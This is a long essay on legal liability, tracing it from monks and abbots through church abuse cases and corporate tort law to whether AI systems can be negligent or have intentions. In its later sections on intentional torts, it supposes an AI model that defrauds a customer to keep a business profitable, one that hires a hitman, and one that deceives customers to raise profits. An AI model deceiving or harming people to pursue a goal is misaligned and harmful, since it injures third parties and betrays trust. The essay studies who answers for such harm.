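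Under English common law, a monk's civil death did not prevent people from suing over his trespasses, which included assaults and the taking of goods. The claimant sued the monk and his abbot together, and medieval writs name an abbot and "his fellow monk" as joint defendants. Because the monk had no property, any damages had to come from what the abbot controlled. Claims against married women worked in much the same way, since the claimant had to sue the husband along with the wife.

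When a monk committed a trespass, the abbot was brought to court with him because the monk could not be sued alone and the abbot controlled the monastery's money. This required no theory of corporate guilt, since the wrong was still the monk's. English judges were more cautious when a monk bought goods on credit, and generally made the abbot pay only if the goods had been used for the monastery's benefit. Victims of a trespass had a stronger case for a broad rule than merchants did, because they could not protect themselves in the way a merchant could by refusing a monk credit.

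### The Church's present rules

Catholic canon law still contains much of this. In some religious orders, members give up all their property when they take final vows and lose the capacity to own anything. The rules about who pays are in the 1983 code.

Under canon 128, the general rule on damage, anyone who unlawfully harms another person, deliberately or through negligence, must repair the harm. This is recognisably the principle of the decretal *Si culpa tua*, and neither text specifies when one person's act counts as the act of an institution.

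Under canon 639, a religious order (an "institute" in the code) must pay the debts it has taken on itself. It must also answer for a contract that a member made while conducting its business on a superior's instructions. A member who made a contract without any permission must answer for it alone, although he may have nothing. But the canon also allows a claim against anyone who has profited from the contract. Ulpian had suggested a similar rule for a town whose officials had cheated someone.

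Under canon 1281, if an administrator of church property performs a legally invalid act, the church body he represents is liable only to the extent that it benefited. If the act was improper but valid, the body is liable in full and can then try to recover its loss from him. An outsider who dealt with the administrator in good faith therefore does not bear the risk that he was breaking the Church's internal rules.

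A case that reached the Roman Rota, one of the Church's highest courts, shows how a claim can succeed in part under these principles. A priest studying in Rome had helped at a shrine run by the Minims, a religious order. He sued the order's superior general for unpaid work, for the loss of his rooms, and for the harm he suffered when the superior passed on a false report that a bishop had punished him. In 1999 the judges rejected the claims about the work and the rooms. They thought that if the rector of the shrine had hired the priest, the rector had done so without his superior's permission and he alone had to answer for it. But they found that the false report had damaged the priest's good name, and awarded him 50 million lire, about €26,000. The decision went to appeal.

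The first part of that ruling gave the priest, at best, a right to be paid by a man who had taken a vow of poverty, which shows the individual rule at its least helpful.

### Child abuse claims in secular courts

The hardest tests of these questions in recent decades have been child sexual abuse cases, which victims have mostly brought in state courts. The abuser is often dead or in prison by the time the victim sues, and he may never have owned anything. Compensation then depends on whether the law can make the order or diocese pay.

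The UK Supreme Court considered this in 2012, in *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society*, often called the Christian Brothers case. About 170 men alleged that they were abused at St William's, a residential school in Yorkshire, between 1958 and 1992. Some of the alleged abusers belonged to the Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order. The order supplied brothers to the school, but other Catholic organisations managed the school and employed the brothers. The lower courts had held that only those organisations were vicariously liable. The organisations appealed because they wanted the order to share the cost of compensation.

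The order had two apparent defences. It was an unincorporated association, a group of people that English law does not treat as a legal person. It also did not employ the brothers, who were bound to it by vows and gave it their earnings. Lord Phillips, giving the court's judgment, treated the order as if it were a corporate body because it had conducted its affairs like one and had substantial assets. He also found that the brothers' relationship with the order had the essential features of employment. The order sent them out to teach, their teaching served its mission, and its rules governed how they lived. In his view, the vows bound them to the order more closely than a contract would have.

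The court then held that the abuse was sufficiently connected with that relationship, because the order had placed the brothers in a school where they lived among vulnerable boys, which greatly increased the risk of abuse. The order was therefore vicariously liable together with the managers. The managers were already liable, so these claimants would have had someone to sue even if the order had not been liable. The judgment matters more for recovery in later cases, where there may be no school manager and an order may be the only solvent defendant.

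English law limits the liability of religious bodies for what their members do. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses was not vicariously liable for a rape by one of its elders. The elder's position was similar to employment, but he had committed the rape in his own home and not while carrying out his duties as an elder. The court added that an organisation's greater ability to pay does not justify extending liability beyond its proper limits. This was a change of emphasis, because Lord Phillips had counted the ability to pay among the policy reasons for vicarious liability.

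In Australia, the first obstacle was finding a defendant. John Ellis, who had been an altar server in Sydney in the 1970s, sued over abuse by a priest who had since died. He sued the archbishop and the trustees who held the archdiocese's property. In 2007 the New South Wales Court of Appeal ruled against him. The archdiocese was an unincorporated association, so he could not sue it. The archbishop had taken office long after the abuse. The trustees were a corporation with plenty of property, but they had not appointed or supervised the priest.

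The result reverses the medieval idea. The canon lawyers had imagined the chapter or monastery as a person so that it could own things. In Sydney, the trustee corporation was a fictional person that owned things, and its existence protected the property because the people who ran the parishes were legally separate from it. Church bodies had not necessarily planned this, since the corporation dated from 1936 and was meant to hold land. But it meant that if the abuser was dead, nobody was answerable to the victim for the harm.

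The parliaments of New South Wales and Victoria reversed this part of the ruling in 2018. Under the new laws, an unincorporated church body facing a child abuse claim can nominate a defendant to stand in for it. If it doesn't, a court can let the claim go ahead against the trustees who hold its property. The claimant must still show that the body was liable.

That second question decided the High Court of Australia's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024). In 1971 Father Bryan Coffey, a priest of the diocese of Ballarat in Victoria, sexually abused a five-year-old boy during pastoral visits to the family's home. Coffey had died by the time of the claim (Australian Government Solicitor, 2024), so the victim sued the diocese through its current bishop, Paul Bird. The trial judge rejected the argument that the diocese had itself been negligent, according to Mondaq's *Landmark High Court ruling on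 vicarious liability abuse law*. It is difficult to prove, fifty years later, what a bishop knew or should have known.

The victim won at first on vicarious liability. Coffey, the priest, was neither an employee nor an agent of the diocese, but the judge looked at the whole relationship between him, the diocese and the boy's family, and found it "akin to employment". The Victorian Court of Appeal agreed. Law and Religion Australia's *Bishop not vicariously liable for abuse by clergy* (2024) describes this as an extension of the first stage of vicarious liability, where a court asks what kinds of relationship can make one party liable for another's wrongs. The English court had extended the same stage in 2012.

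The High Court unanimously allowed the diocese's appeal. It confined vicarious liability to employment, which also excludes wrongs by volunteers and independent contractors, according to Crown Law's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym)*. This makes the law more certain, because a court can usually tell whether someone is an employee more easily than it can judge how closely a relationship resembles employment. But it also makes a victim's compensation depend on how a church organises its clergy, which a five-year-old cannot influence.

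New South Wales had already passed a statute making organisations vicariously liable for abuse by people in roles akin to employment, but it covers only abuse committed after October 2018. It does not help most of the people now suing over abuse in the 1960s and 1970s.

The victim in *Bird* also tried to rely on a non-delegable duty, which is a duty of care that an organisation cannot fulfil merely by giving the work to someone suitable. If that person fails to take care, the organisation has broken its own duty. The High Court of Australia would not consider this argument because the victim had not raised it at trial and nobody had tested the facts behind it, so it remained open.

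In February 2026 a majority of Australia's High Court held that the diocese of Maitland-Newcastle, in New South Wales, had owed a non-delegable duty to a boy in a priest's care, and that the priest's deliberate abuse had breached it. A victim can therefore sometimes recover damages from an Australian diocese even if the priest was not its employee, but must still prove that the diocese had taken on responsibility for the victim's care.

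## How corporations became liable in tort, and how an AI system differs

In the church abuse cases, everyone took it for granted that an organization without a mind could owe damages for a tort. English judges had argued about this for much of the nineteenth century. They had read in their textbooks that a corporation had no soul, and some concluded that it could not be dishonest or malicious.

### Coke, Blackstone and the Thurlow saying

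The phrase became famous in English law through Sir Edward Coke's report of Sutton's Hospital (1612). Thomas Sutton had bought the Charterhouse, a former monastery in London, to turn it into a charitable house for the poor. A royal charter made a group of governors into a corporation to run it. Sutton died before the hospital opened, and his heir argued that the corporation was void because nobody could govern a hospital that did not exist.

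Coke replied, in *Part Ten of the Reports*, that a corporation is "invisible, immortal" and exists only in the contemplation of the law, so a hospital that existed only as a plan was enough to support its name. He added that, as a result, corporations cannot commit treason or be outlawed or excommunicated, "for they have no souls", and must appear in court through an attorney. His list does not include fraud, trespass or other civil wrongs. A few pages earlier, Coke had explained that every corporation can sue and be sued, even if its charter does not say so. His remark about souls therefore did not protect a corporation from a claim for money, and the case itself had nothing to do with wrongdoing.

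McWhorter (2017), in *The Morality of Corporate Persons*, argues that Coke found too little to work with in English law, so he borrowed the canonists' persona ficta. That is plausible, since Durand had given the same reason for the ban on excommunication. McWhorter also calls this the first time an English court had to deal with corporate existence, but Coke's report cites many cases about priors, deans and boroughs, going back to the fourteenth century. Maitland (1900), in *The Corporation Sole*, reports the view that English lawyers adopted the fiction theory at the end of the Middle Ages and imposed it, often half-heartedly, on older English materials.

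William Blackstone repeated Coke's point in the eighteenth century, with some irony. A corporation cannot be excommunicated, he wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, because it has no soul, "as is gravely observed by sir Edward Coke". He concluded that church courts had no authority to summon corporations, because those courts acted only for the health of the soul. He also thought that a corporation could not commit treason, felony or any other crime, although its members could do so as individuals.

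Blackstone wrote that nobody could sue a corporation for battery, because it "can neither beat, nor be beaten". This argument depends on the corporation having no body, so it doesn't extend to wrongs that people commit without physical force. In a footnote he cited Ulpian's passage on fraud as authority that only the directors answer for a corporation's misbehaviour, but he left out what Ulpian said about money the townsmen had gained. Yet on the next page he explained that a court could make a corporation respond to a lawsuit by seizing its land and goods, since no officer could arrest it.

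The best-known version of the argument is a joke by Edward Thurlow, Lord Chancellor in the late eighteenth century, who supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations* (2022) traces the quotation to a history of Europe that Archibald Alison published in 1852, 46 years after Thurlow died. John Poynder printed a plainer version in 1844, in which corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" and therefore do as they like.

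*No body to incarcerate* (2025), a blog post whose author checked the books, found that Poynder gave his source only as "Miscellaneous", a label he used partly for things he remembered reading but could no longer trace. The blogger still prefers Poynder's wording because Poynder collected quotations seriously and his life overlapped with Thurlow's. That wording may well be the better of the two, but neither is good evidence of what Thurlow said. The ending people sometimes add, that by God a corporation ought to have both, seems to belong to someone else. H. L. Mencken's dictionary of quotations credits it to an unnamed judge in the American West.

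Whoever said it was complaining about punishment. A company that nobody can kick may still dislike paying damages.

### From the employee's act to the employee's malice

To make companies pay for their employees' wrongs, judges needed a reason to hold an employer liable for what an employee did, and they already had one for human employers. Around 1700, a merchant named Nichols sold silk through a factor, an agent who traded for him overseas, and the factor passed off one kind of silk as another. Nichols himself had deceived nobody, but Chief Justice Holt held him answerable "though not criminaliter yet civiliter", meaning in a civil claim but not a criminal one. Holt reasoned that somebody had to lose by the deceit, and that it should be the man who had trusted the deceiver rather than a stranger.

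Holt's reason does not depend on the employer's state of mind, so it applies equally to an employer that has no mind. Judges accepted this fairly easily when the wrong was a physical act. In *Maund v Monmouthshire Canal Company* (1842), for instance, the court allowed a trespass claim against the company for what its agent had done.

Fraud was harder because it requires dishonesty, and a company has no mind to be dishonest with. The doctrine of ultra vires ("beyond the powers") was a second obstacle, since it held that a corporation could do only what its charter authorised. As McWhorter explains, an act outside the charter was logically impossible for the corporate person, and no charter authorises fraud.

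In the leading case, Barwick was supplying oats on credit to a customer of the English Joint Stock Bank, who needed them for a government contract. Barwick wanted better security before he sent any more, so the bank's manager promised in writing that once the government had paid, the bank would honour the customer's cheque to Barwick before making any other payment, except to itself. The manager did not mention that the customer owed the bank £12,000, and when the government's money arrived, the bank kept all of it.

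In *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867), Mr Justice Willes saw no sensible distinction between fraud and any other wrong. He said that a master answers for every wrong his servant commits in the course of the service and for the master's benefit, even if the master neither ordered it nor knew of it. Willes admitted that the bank had not authorised this particular act, but said it had "put the agent in his place to do that class of acts". The charter was no obstacle either, because the bank had power to give guarantees and the manager was giving one.

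Lawyers then argued for 45 years about the words "for the master's benefit", until the House of Lords settled the question in *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912). Emily Lloyd, a widow, had asked a firm of solicitors how to get a better return on all she owned, a £450 mortgage and two cottages that had cost her £540. The firm's managing clerk gave her two documents, which she signed without reading. They transferred everything to him, and he used it to deal with his own debts. Frederick Smith, the firm's only partner, knew nothing about this and gained nothing from it, but the House of Lords held him liable. Since even a human employer can be liable for an employee's fraud without being at fault, a court can hold a bank liable without finding that the bank has a mind.

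The last obstacle to holding corporations liable in tort was malice. In *Abrath v North Eastern Railway* (1886), where a doctor had sued a railway for malicious prosecution, Lord Bramwell said that a fictitious person was "incapable of malice or of motive". He thought this held even if every director, or every shareholder at a general meeting, approved the act for improper reasons. His view is close to Savigny's, and it is consistent, because a company that cannot have a motive does not acquire one however many of its directors are malicious.

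The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from the British colonies, rejected Bramwell's view in *The Citizens Life Assurance Company Limited v Brown* (1904). An insurance company in New South Wales employed Fitzpatrick as its "superintendent of agencies", on a weekly salary plus commission, and he had sent out a circular containing a malicious libel. *Whether a Company is liable for a libel* (2016) reprints the passage in which the judges said that opinions like Bramwell's "have not prevailed". Once the law regards corporations as persons who act through agents and servants, the judges found it difficult to see why the ordinary rules about agents and servants should not apply. Courts already applied those rules to companies in cases of contract, tort and fraud, so the judges considered an exception for malicious libels unprincipled.

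The judges found malice in Fitzpatrick rather than in the company, and held the company liable because he had published the libel in the course of his job.

### When the fault has to be the company's own

One can describe that result either as vicarious liability for Fitzpatrick's tort or as attribution of his malice to the company. Lord Sumption insisted on the difference in the UK Supreme Court case *Jetivia v Bilta* (2015). He thought judges had been able to extend vicarious liability so far partly because it involves no finding that the employer was at fault. An employer may have to pay for the acts of even its most junior employee, including crimes it had expressly forbidden. Rules that depend on culpability, by contrast, require the company itself to be at fault.

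The House of Lords faced such a rule in *Lennard's Carrying Company Limited v Asiatic Petroleum Company Limited* (1915). A ship with defective boilers had run aground, and its cargo of benzine had burned. A statute excused the shipowner, a company, if the loss had happened without its "actual fault or privity". Viscount Haldane agreed that a corporation is "an abstraction" with no mind of its own. He therefore looked for a person whose action was "the very action of the company itself", and decided that the managing director was that person.

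In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* (1995), Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is no such thing as "the company as such" behind the rules that attribute people's acts to it. To say that a company cannot do something, he explained, means only that the rules would not count anyone's doing it as the company's act. An investment manager at Meridian, who was not a director, had bought a large block of shares without the board's knowledge and without making the disclosure that New Zealand law required. The Privy Council treated his knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could escape the disclosure rule by keeping its board uninformed.

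The answer can also change with the purpose of the claim. In *Bilta*, the liquidators of an insolvent company alleged that its two directors had used it for a tax fraud in carbon credits, with help from outsiders. The outsiders argued that the company could not sue because it was a party to the fraud. The court refused to attribute the directors' dishonesty to the company in this claim, because doing so would have protected the people who had ruined it.

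Criminal law followed tort law. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), two of the railroad's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar, and a federal statute treated an employee's act as the railroad's. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. Johannes Teutonicus had raised a similar objection about the dead canons, though his concerned souls rather than money. The US Supreme Court rejected the railroad's argument. It went "only a step farther" than the civil rule about agents, because the justices thought immunity would leave the government unable to control the companies that did most of the country's business. English criminal courts did not reach a similar position until 1944, and they still looked for an individual with a guilty mind whom they could identify with the company.

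### Theories of the corporate person

Meanwhile, legal theorists argued about what kind of thing the courts were holding liable. Gierke rejected the fiction theory and thought that a corporation was a real person. In Maitland's summary of his theory, the group is a living organism with "a will of its own". Gierke's view makes corporate wrongdoing easy to explain, since anything that can will and act can do wrong.

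The fiction theory does not require that corporations be exempt from tort liability, though it seems to point that way, as it did for Savigny and Bramwell. Dewey quotes the American lawyer Arthur Machen, who replied in 1911 that anyone who can imagine that a corporation is a person can also imagine that this person has a mind. Maitland's objection was more practical. Writing about medieval attempts to name the owner of a parish church, where the candidates included a patron saint and the Bride of Christ, he remarked that "persons who can never be in the wrong" are no use to a court.

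Dewey thought the whole argument started in the wrong place. He proposed that "person" in law need mean only a "right-and-duty-bearing unit", a phrase he took from Maitland. We can correctly call a wine dry even though it lacks the properties of dry solids. In the same way, a court that calls a company a person means only that it has certain rights and duties, whether or not it has a soul or a will. Kurki describes a stricter version of this idea in the work of the jurist Hans Kelsen, for whom a legal person simply is a bundle of rights and duties. Lord Hoffmann takes much the same view in *Meridian*.

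Dewey defined a legal person by its consequences, so the label should go only to things that act differently when given rights and duties. It makes sense to give duties to human beings and corporations because duties change what they do, whereas molecules and trees would behave exactly as before. He treated states of mind similarly. Courts judge negligence by what someone did and what came of it, and Dewey thought it a mistake to look for an inner force called neglect.

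Dewey also wrote that the older no-soul theory gives a corporation "considerable room in which to manoeuvre". As an entity, the corporation had clear title to its property, but when somebody wanted to hold it to an obligation, it could plead that it was only a fiction, and the shareholders behind it were hard to reach. Dewey noticed too that no theory reliably served one side. Some people had insisted that trade unions were real persons in order to make them liable, while others had denied it to protect the unions' property.

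In 1953 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reported that many considered the controversy dead. Christian List and Philip Pettit revived part of it in *Group Agency* (2011), but without treating a group as a living organism. They define an agent as anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and acts on that picture to pursue goals. They argue that a group with suitable procedures can do this, and that its views need not match those of its members.

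In a hypothetical case, three managers must decide whether their company will recall a heater. Company policy requires a recall if a fault is dangerous and a repair would fix it.

| | Is the fault dangerous? | Would the repair work? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The managers reject the recall if they vote only on that, but if they vote on the two questions and follow their policy, the company recalls the heater even though two of its three managers oppose it. To act consistently over time, a company has to let its procedures override what most of its managers think on some questions. List and Pettit conclude that the group is an agent in its own right. They would hold it responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which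 one it takes.

This matters most when no individual has done enough wrong to be held responsible for the result. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution collapsed because English law required prosecutors to prove that at least one senior individual was guilty, and they could not. List and Pettit use the disaster to argue for holding the company itself responsible.

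List extended the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that companies and AI systems can both be agents that pursue goals without being human, and he tentatively accepts that both could be morally responsible if they meet the same conditions. He does not claim that current AI systems meet them, and until AI systems do, he would allow autonomous ones in high-stakes settings only if someone else has agreed to take on the liability. Companies still differ greatly from AI systems because they have people inside them, however independent their procedures make them.

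### If the AI system is the monastery

Neither a monastery nor an AI system has a soul, which is why they are often compared, but a monastery acted through people. If it broke a neighbour's dam, an abbot had given the order and his servants had done the digging, so a canon lawyer who denied that the monastery had committed a delict could still name somebody who had. An AI system contains only software and numerical parameters. When the clinic's agent misreads an urgent message, no person within the system has made the mistake, and there may be no offender at all. This is the worry behind talk of a responsibility gap.

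The developer's engineers are outside the system, whereas monks were members of their monastery. The engineers have more in common with Thomas Sutton, who paid for the Charterhouse but was not one of its governors. Blackstone explained that because a corporation's members are "subject to human frailties", the law provided a visitor who could inspect it and correct what had gone wrong. For a charity, the visitor was normally the founder or someone he had appointed. A developer or an operator may have a similar duty to watch over its system. If it neglects that duty, the fault is its own, and a claimant has to prove that fault with evidence other than the system's lack of a soul.

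Most of the devices that made corporations liable also fail on this reading. Accursius counted a majority's decision as the act of the whole body, and Haldane looked for the person whose action was the company's, so both needed a human decision. Vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer, such as the bank's manager or the insurance company's Fitzpatrick. Innocent IV let victims sue a monastery for its rulers' delicts, but the monastery had land and money, and an AI system currently owns nothing.

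Bramwell's objection is stronger for AI systems than it was for railways. The courts answered him by attributing an employee's malice to the company, but an AI system has no employees. Lord Sumption observed in *Bilta* that a company is autonomous in law but not in fact, since human agents make its decisions. An AI agent is closer to the reverse, because it can carry out a long task without anyone deciding the steps but has no legal standing of its own.

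Johannes and Innocent wanted to spare the corporate body because its innocent members would suffer. This medieval argument for leniency doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no members. Durand's point about the soul is still correct, but it shows only that nobody can excommunicate an AI system.

Dewey would allow a legislature to make the system a person if having duties changed what it did. A company that loses a lawsuit changes its behaviour because its managers read the judgment and worry about the next one. An AI system changes mainly when a developer retrains it or an operator rewrites its instructions. For now, a duty imposed on the system would affect its conduct largely through the developer and operator, and it would be simpler to impose the duty on them directly.

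### If the AI company is the monastery

The comparison works much better if the monastery is the company that builds or uses the system. The company's human staff correspond to the monks, and the AI system is part of its property, more like the monastery's mill or the ox in Bernard of Pavia's collection. Everything courts have accepted since *Barwick* then applies. If an engineer carelessly skips a safety test, or the clinic's manager learns that the agent is misreading messages and does nothing, the employer answers for that negligence. It cannot reply that it has no soul or that its shareholders are innocent, because courts rejected both arguments long ago.

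This reading also leaves less of the room that Dewey warned about. A company might like to present its system as its own product when it collects the fees, and as an independent agent when something goes wrong. If the company is the defendant, calling the system independent does not help it much, because the claimant can ask what its staff did before they released an independent agent.

But attribution only transfers a human being's wrong to the company. If every engineer and manager took reasonable care and the system still misread the message, there is no wrong to transfer. A similar difficulty arises when the fault lies in many small lapses, as it did on the ferry. One engineer may know that the system struggles with misspelled drug names, while a colleague knows that the clinic's patients often misspell them, and neither knows enough to be careless. List and Pettit's approach would help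 here, since the test is whether the company organised itself badly, which does not require one guilty employee.

A court or legislature could also treat the AI system as a monk, or in modern terms as an employee. Willes's phrase fits well, because a clinic that gives an agent its patients' messages has put it in a nurse's place to do that class of acts. If Lord Hoffmann is right that attribution is only a matter of rules, nothing in logic prevents a new rule that counts the agent's output as the clinic's own act. Holt's reason supports such a rule, since the clinic, not the patient, chose to trust the agent. But Willes made the master answer for his servant's wrongs, and a careful clerk's honest mistake was not a wrong. Before a court could apply his rule to the clinic, it would need a standard for telling when a machine's mistake is careless.

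## Whether an AI system can be negligent

A court that wanted to treat the clinic's agent like an employee would have to decide when its mistakes are careless. The agent could be negligent even if it has no soul, as long as negligence law does not require the quality it lacks. Having no soul could mean that the agent cannot understand a duty, choose to act differently, be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, or pay damages, and all of these may be true.

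### The objective standard

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer's hayrick caught fire after his neighbours had warned him and he had answered that he would chance it. His lawyers argued that the jury should ask only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he could not help lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that such a rule would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held the farmer to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

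Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, gives a practical reason for holding defendants to a standard of ordinary care whatever their abilities, which is that a court cannot easily find out what a defendant was thinking or capable of. The rule also protects everyone's right to expect ordinary care from others. In a 1919 Minnesota case, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. A driver with ordinary senses could have stopped in time, so the man was liable even if he had done his best. Lawfare applies the same reasoning to people who build AI models. An unpaid hobbyist would face the same standard as a paid expert, just as newly licensed teenagers face the same standard as racing drivers.

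So a defendant can be negligent without understanding the particular danger he has created. But the farmer could understand duties in general, and Tindal did not have to consider a defendant who could understand no duties at all. Holmes, who approved of the rule, made exceptions for distinct defects that anyone could recognise, such as blindness.

### Children and people with mental illness

Courts make allowances for children. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old English schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The Court of Appeal found that the other girl was not negligent because an ordinary 15-year-old would not have foreseen the injury. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, a summary that US courts often follow, treats children under five as incapable of negligence.

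The allowance usually ends when a child engages in a dangerous adult activity. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Washington held a 13-year-old snowmobile driver to an adult's standard of care. Other people can see that a child is playing and keep their distance, but they cannot protect themselves in the same way from a child driving a fast machine.

The law makes much less allowance for adults with a mental illness. In *Breunig v American Family Insurance* (1970), a Wisconsin driver crashed into a truck while believing that God was steering her car. The court accepted that a sudden delusion could excuse a driver, as a sudden heart attack would. It still upheld the verdict against her, because she had had delusions before and the jury could find that she had been warned. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with undiagnosed schizophrenia set himself alight in his nephew's home and badly burned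 the nephew, who was trying to save him. The English Court of Appeal held that the uncle had fallen below the standard of a reasonable person, and that his illness did not excuse him because it had not entirely removed his control over his actions.

These cases suggest that negligence requires some minimal capacity, which a toddler lacks and a seriously deluded adult may still have. A developer might argue that its system is closer to the toddler. But the reason for leniency toward children does not apply to the clinic's agent, even if it understands less than a child does, because it is doing a nurse's job and patients who message it cannot see how little it understands.

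### Choice, deterrence and payment

The lack of choice comes closer to a defence. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had starved his brain of glucose. The Court of Appeal found that he was not negligent, because the illness had impaired his control of the lorry and he had no reason to suspect it. His failure did not come from clumsiness or stupidity, as the farmer's had.

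It is hard to say which of these drivers the agent resembles. It reads each message and ranks some above others, which an unconscious driver could not do. But it does so by calculation, and nothing in it corresponds to deciding to be more careful. Courts don't ask whether a human defendant had free will in any deep sense, and the farmer's best efforts were no defense, so negligence law evidently requires less of a defendant than a philosopher might. Courts have not had to decide how much less, because until recently only people performed a nurse's task.

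Deterrence is a purpose of negligence law, but a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant could have been deterred. In *Dunnage v Randall*, the nephew could sue his uncle's estate even though the uncle had died in the fire and no judgment could change his behaviour. Abbott accepts that the prospect of liability would not influence a computer as it might a person, and concludes that someone else should pay. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies design AI agents to obey human laws, which would influence the agents without depending on fear.

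A defendant can be negligent without having any money, although a claim against them is then worthless. Under *Si culpa tua*, a careless monk owed compensation even though he had taken a vow of poverty.

### Torts that need intention or knowledge

An AI system's lack of a mind matters more in torts other than negligence. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence* separates negligence from the intentional torts, which require intention. Fraud also depends on the defendant's state of mind. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. They honestly expected to get official consent, but the authorities refused most of it. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud, because fraud requires a person to make a false statement knowing it is false, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true.

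If a court applied that test to an AI system, a company might avoid liability by letting software make the false statements. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to prevent this. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, much as it already treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. Or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

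Ayres and Balkin think the usual reasons for examining a defendant's state of mind do not apply to machines. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This requirement protects speakers who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. An AI program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. To the objection that the public has an interest in hearing what the program produces, they reply that courts do not excuse a malicious human speaker because an audience wanted to listen.

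Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described a lawsuit as accusing him of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or had acted with the required knowledge. The court could reach that conclusion without deciding what, if anything, ChatGPT had believed.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has an intention in the sense tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. He sees little difficulty in saying that a model that hired a hitman would commit an intentional wrong.

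The disagreement can affect whether a victim recovers anything. Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a customer to do so. If the law treats this as only the developer's carelessness, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law does not usually compensate people who have lost only money and have no special relationship with the defendant. Ramakrishnan would therefore extend the developer's duty of care to cases where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

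A court could accept the evidence of purpose that Ramakrishnan finds persuasive and still agree with Ayres and Balkin about who should answer for the harm. A system that reliably deceives customers to raise profits is dangerous in a different way from one that makes random errors, and its developer ought to have tested for that danger, whether or not a court finds the system wicked.

### Proposals for a reasonable machine

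Several writers have tried to supply the standard that the clinic case needs. The simplest proposal is to keep the human standard. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, suggests using the law's reasonable person to guide how AI systems should behave, because people set the norms in many of the settings where these systems now work.

Abbott notes that the victim of a human driver usually has to prove negligence, while the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury is likely to be strictly liable. He thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer software. He would therefore let a supplier avoid strict liability by showing that its machine was safer on average than a reasonable person. The victim would then have to prove that the machine's act was careless, whatever the quality of its design. This rule would apply only to tasks that a person could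 have done, such as steering a taxi. The supplier of a self-driving taxi would still be strictly liable for harm caused by a faulty engine.

Suppose nurses misread 1 urgent message in 1,000 and the clinic's agent misreads 1 in 2,000. The agent then qualifies for Abbott's negligence test. If the message it misread said "crushing chest pain since last night", a reasonable nurse would have seen that it was urgent, and the supplier would lose. If the message was so garbled that a careful nurse could have misread it too, the patient would probably lose.

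*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard. In an earlier article, Chagal-Feferkorn noted that a doctor and a program may give a patient the same wrong diagnosis, yet the law treats the two errors very differently. That article modelled the new standard on the reasonable person or the reasonable professional. The 2021 article adjusts it for differences between human and algorithmic decisions. This seems sensible, because an AI agent does not get tired at the end of a shift but may be misled by a spelling mistake that a nurse would barely notice.

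Ayres and Balkin compare the conduct of the people behind an AI system with that of other people. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product and examine the care its designers took. They would not ask whether a reasonable journalist would have published the claim, because a language model does not research a story as a journalist does. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lighten anyone's duty. For instance, the clinic could not defend a worse triage service by saying that software now provides it.

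Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that a human standard is too low for machines that can and should do better, and that there are often too few similar algorithms to compare. Under his test, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all the humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work, taken together. With invented figures for urgent messages, and assuming that misreadings are equally likely to cause injury whoever makes them, the test works like this:

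| | Nurses' misreadings | AI agents' misreadings | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few clinics use agents | 90 in 90,000 | 5 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Most clinics use better agents | 10 in 10,000 | 9 in 90,000 | About 1 in 5,260 |

The clinic's agent misreads 1 in 2,000 messages in both periods, yet it passes the test in the first and fails in the second, although it has not changed. The test gives the clinic a good reason to upgrade, but it does not fit individual cases well. In the first period, the patient with crushing chest pain would lose because the agent's overall record was good. In the second, a patient whose message had baffled everyone might win.

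### When machines outperform people

Once machines are safer than people, Abbott would judge people against machines. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour. Today, a driver who could not stop in time might not be liable. Under Abbott's rule, the driver would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet.

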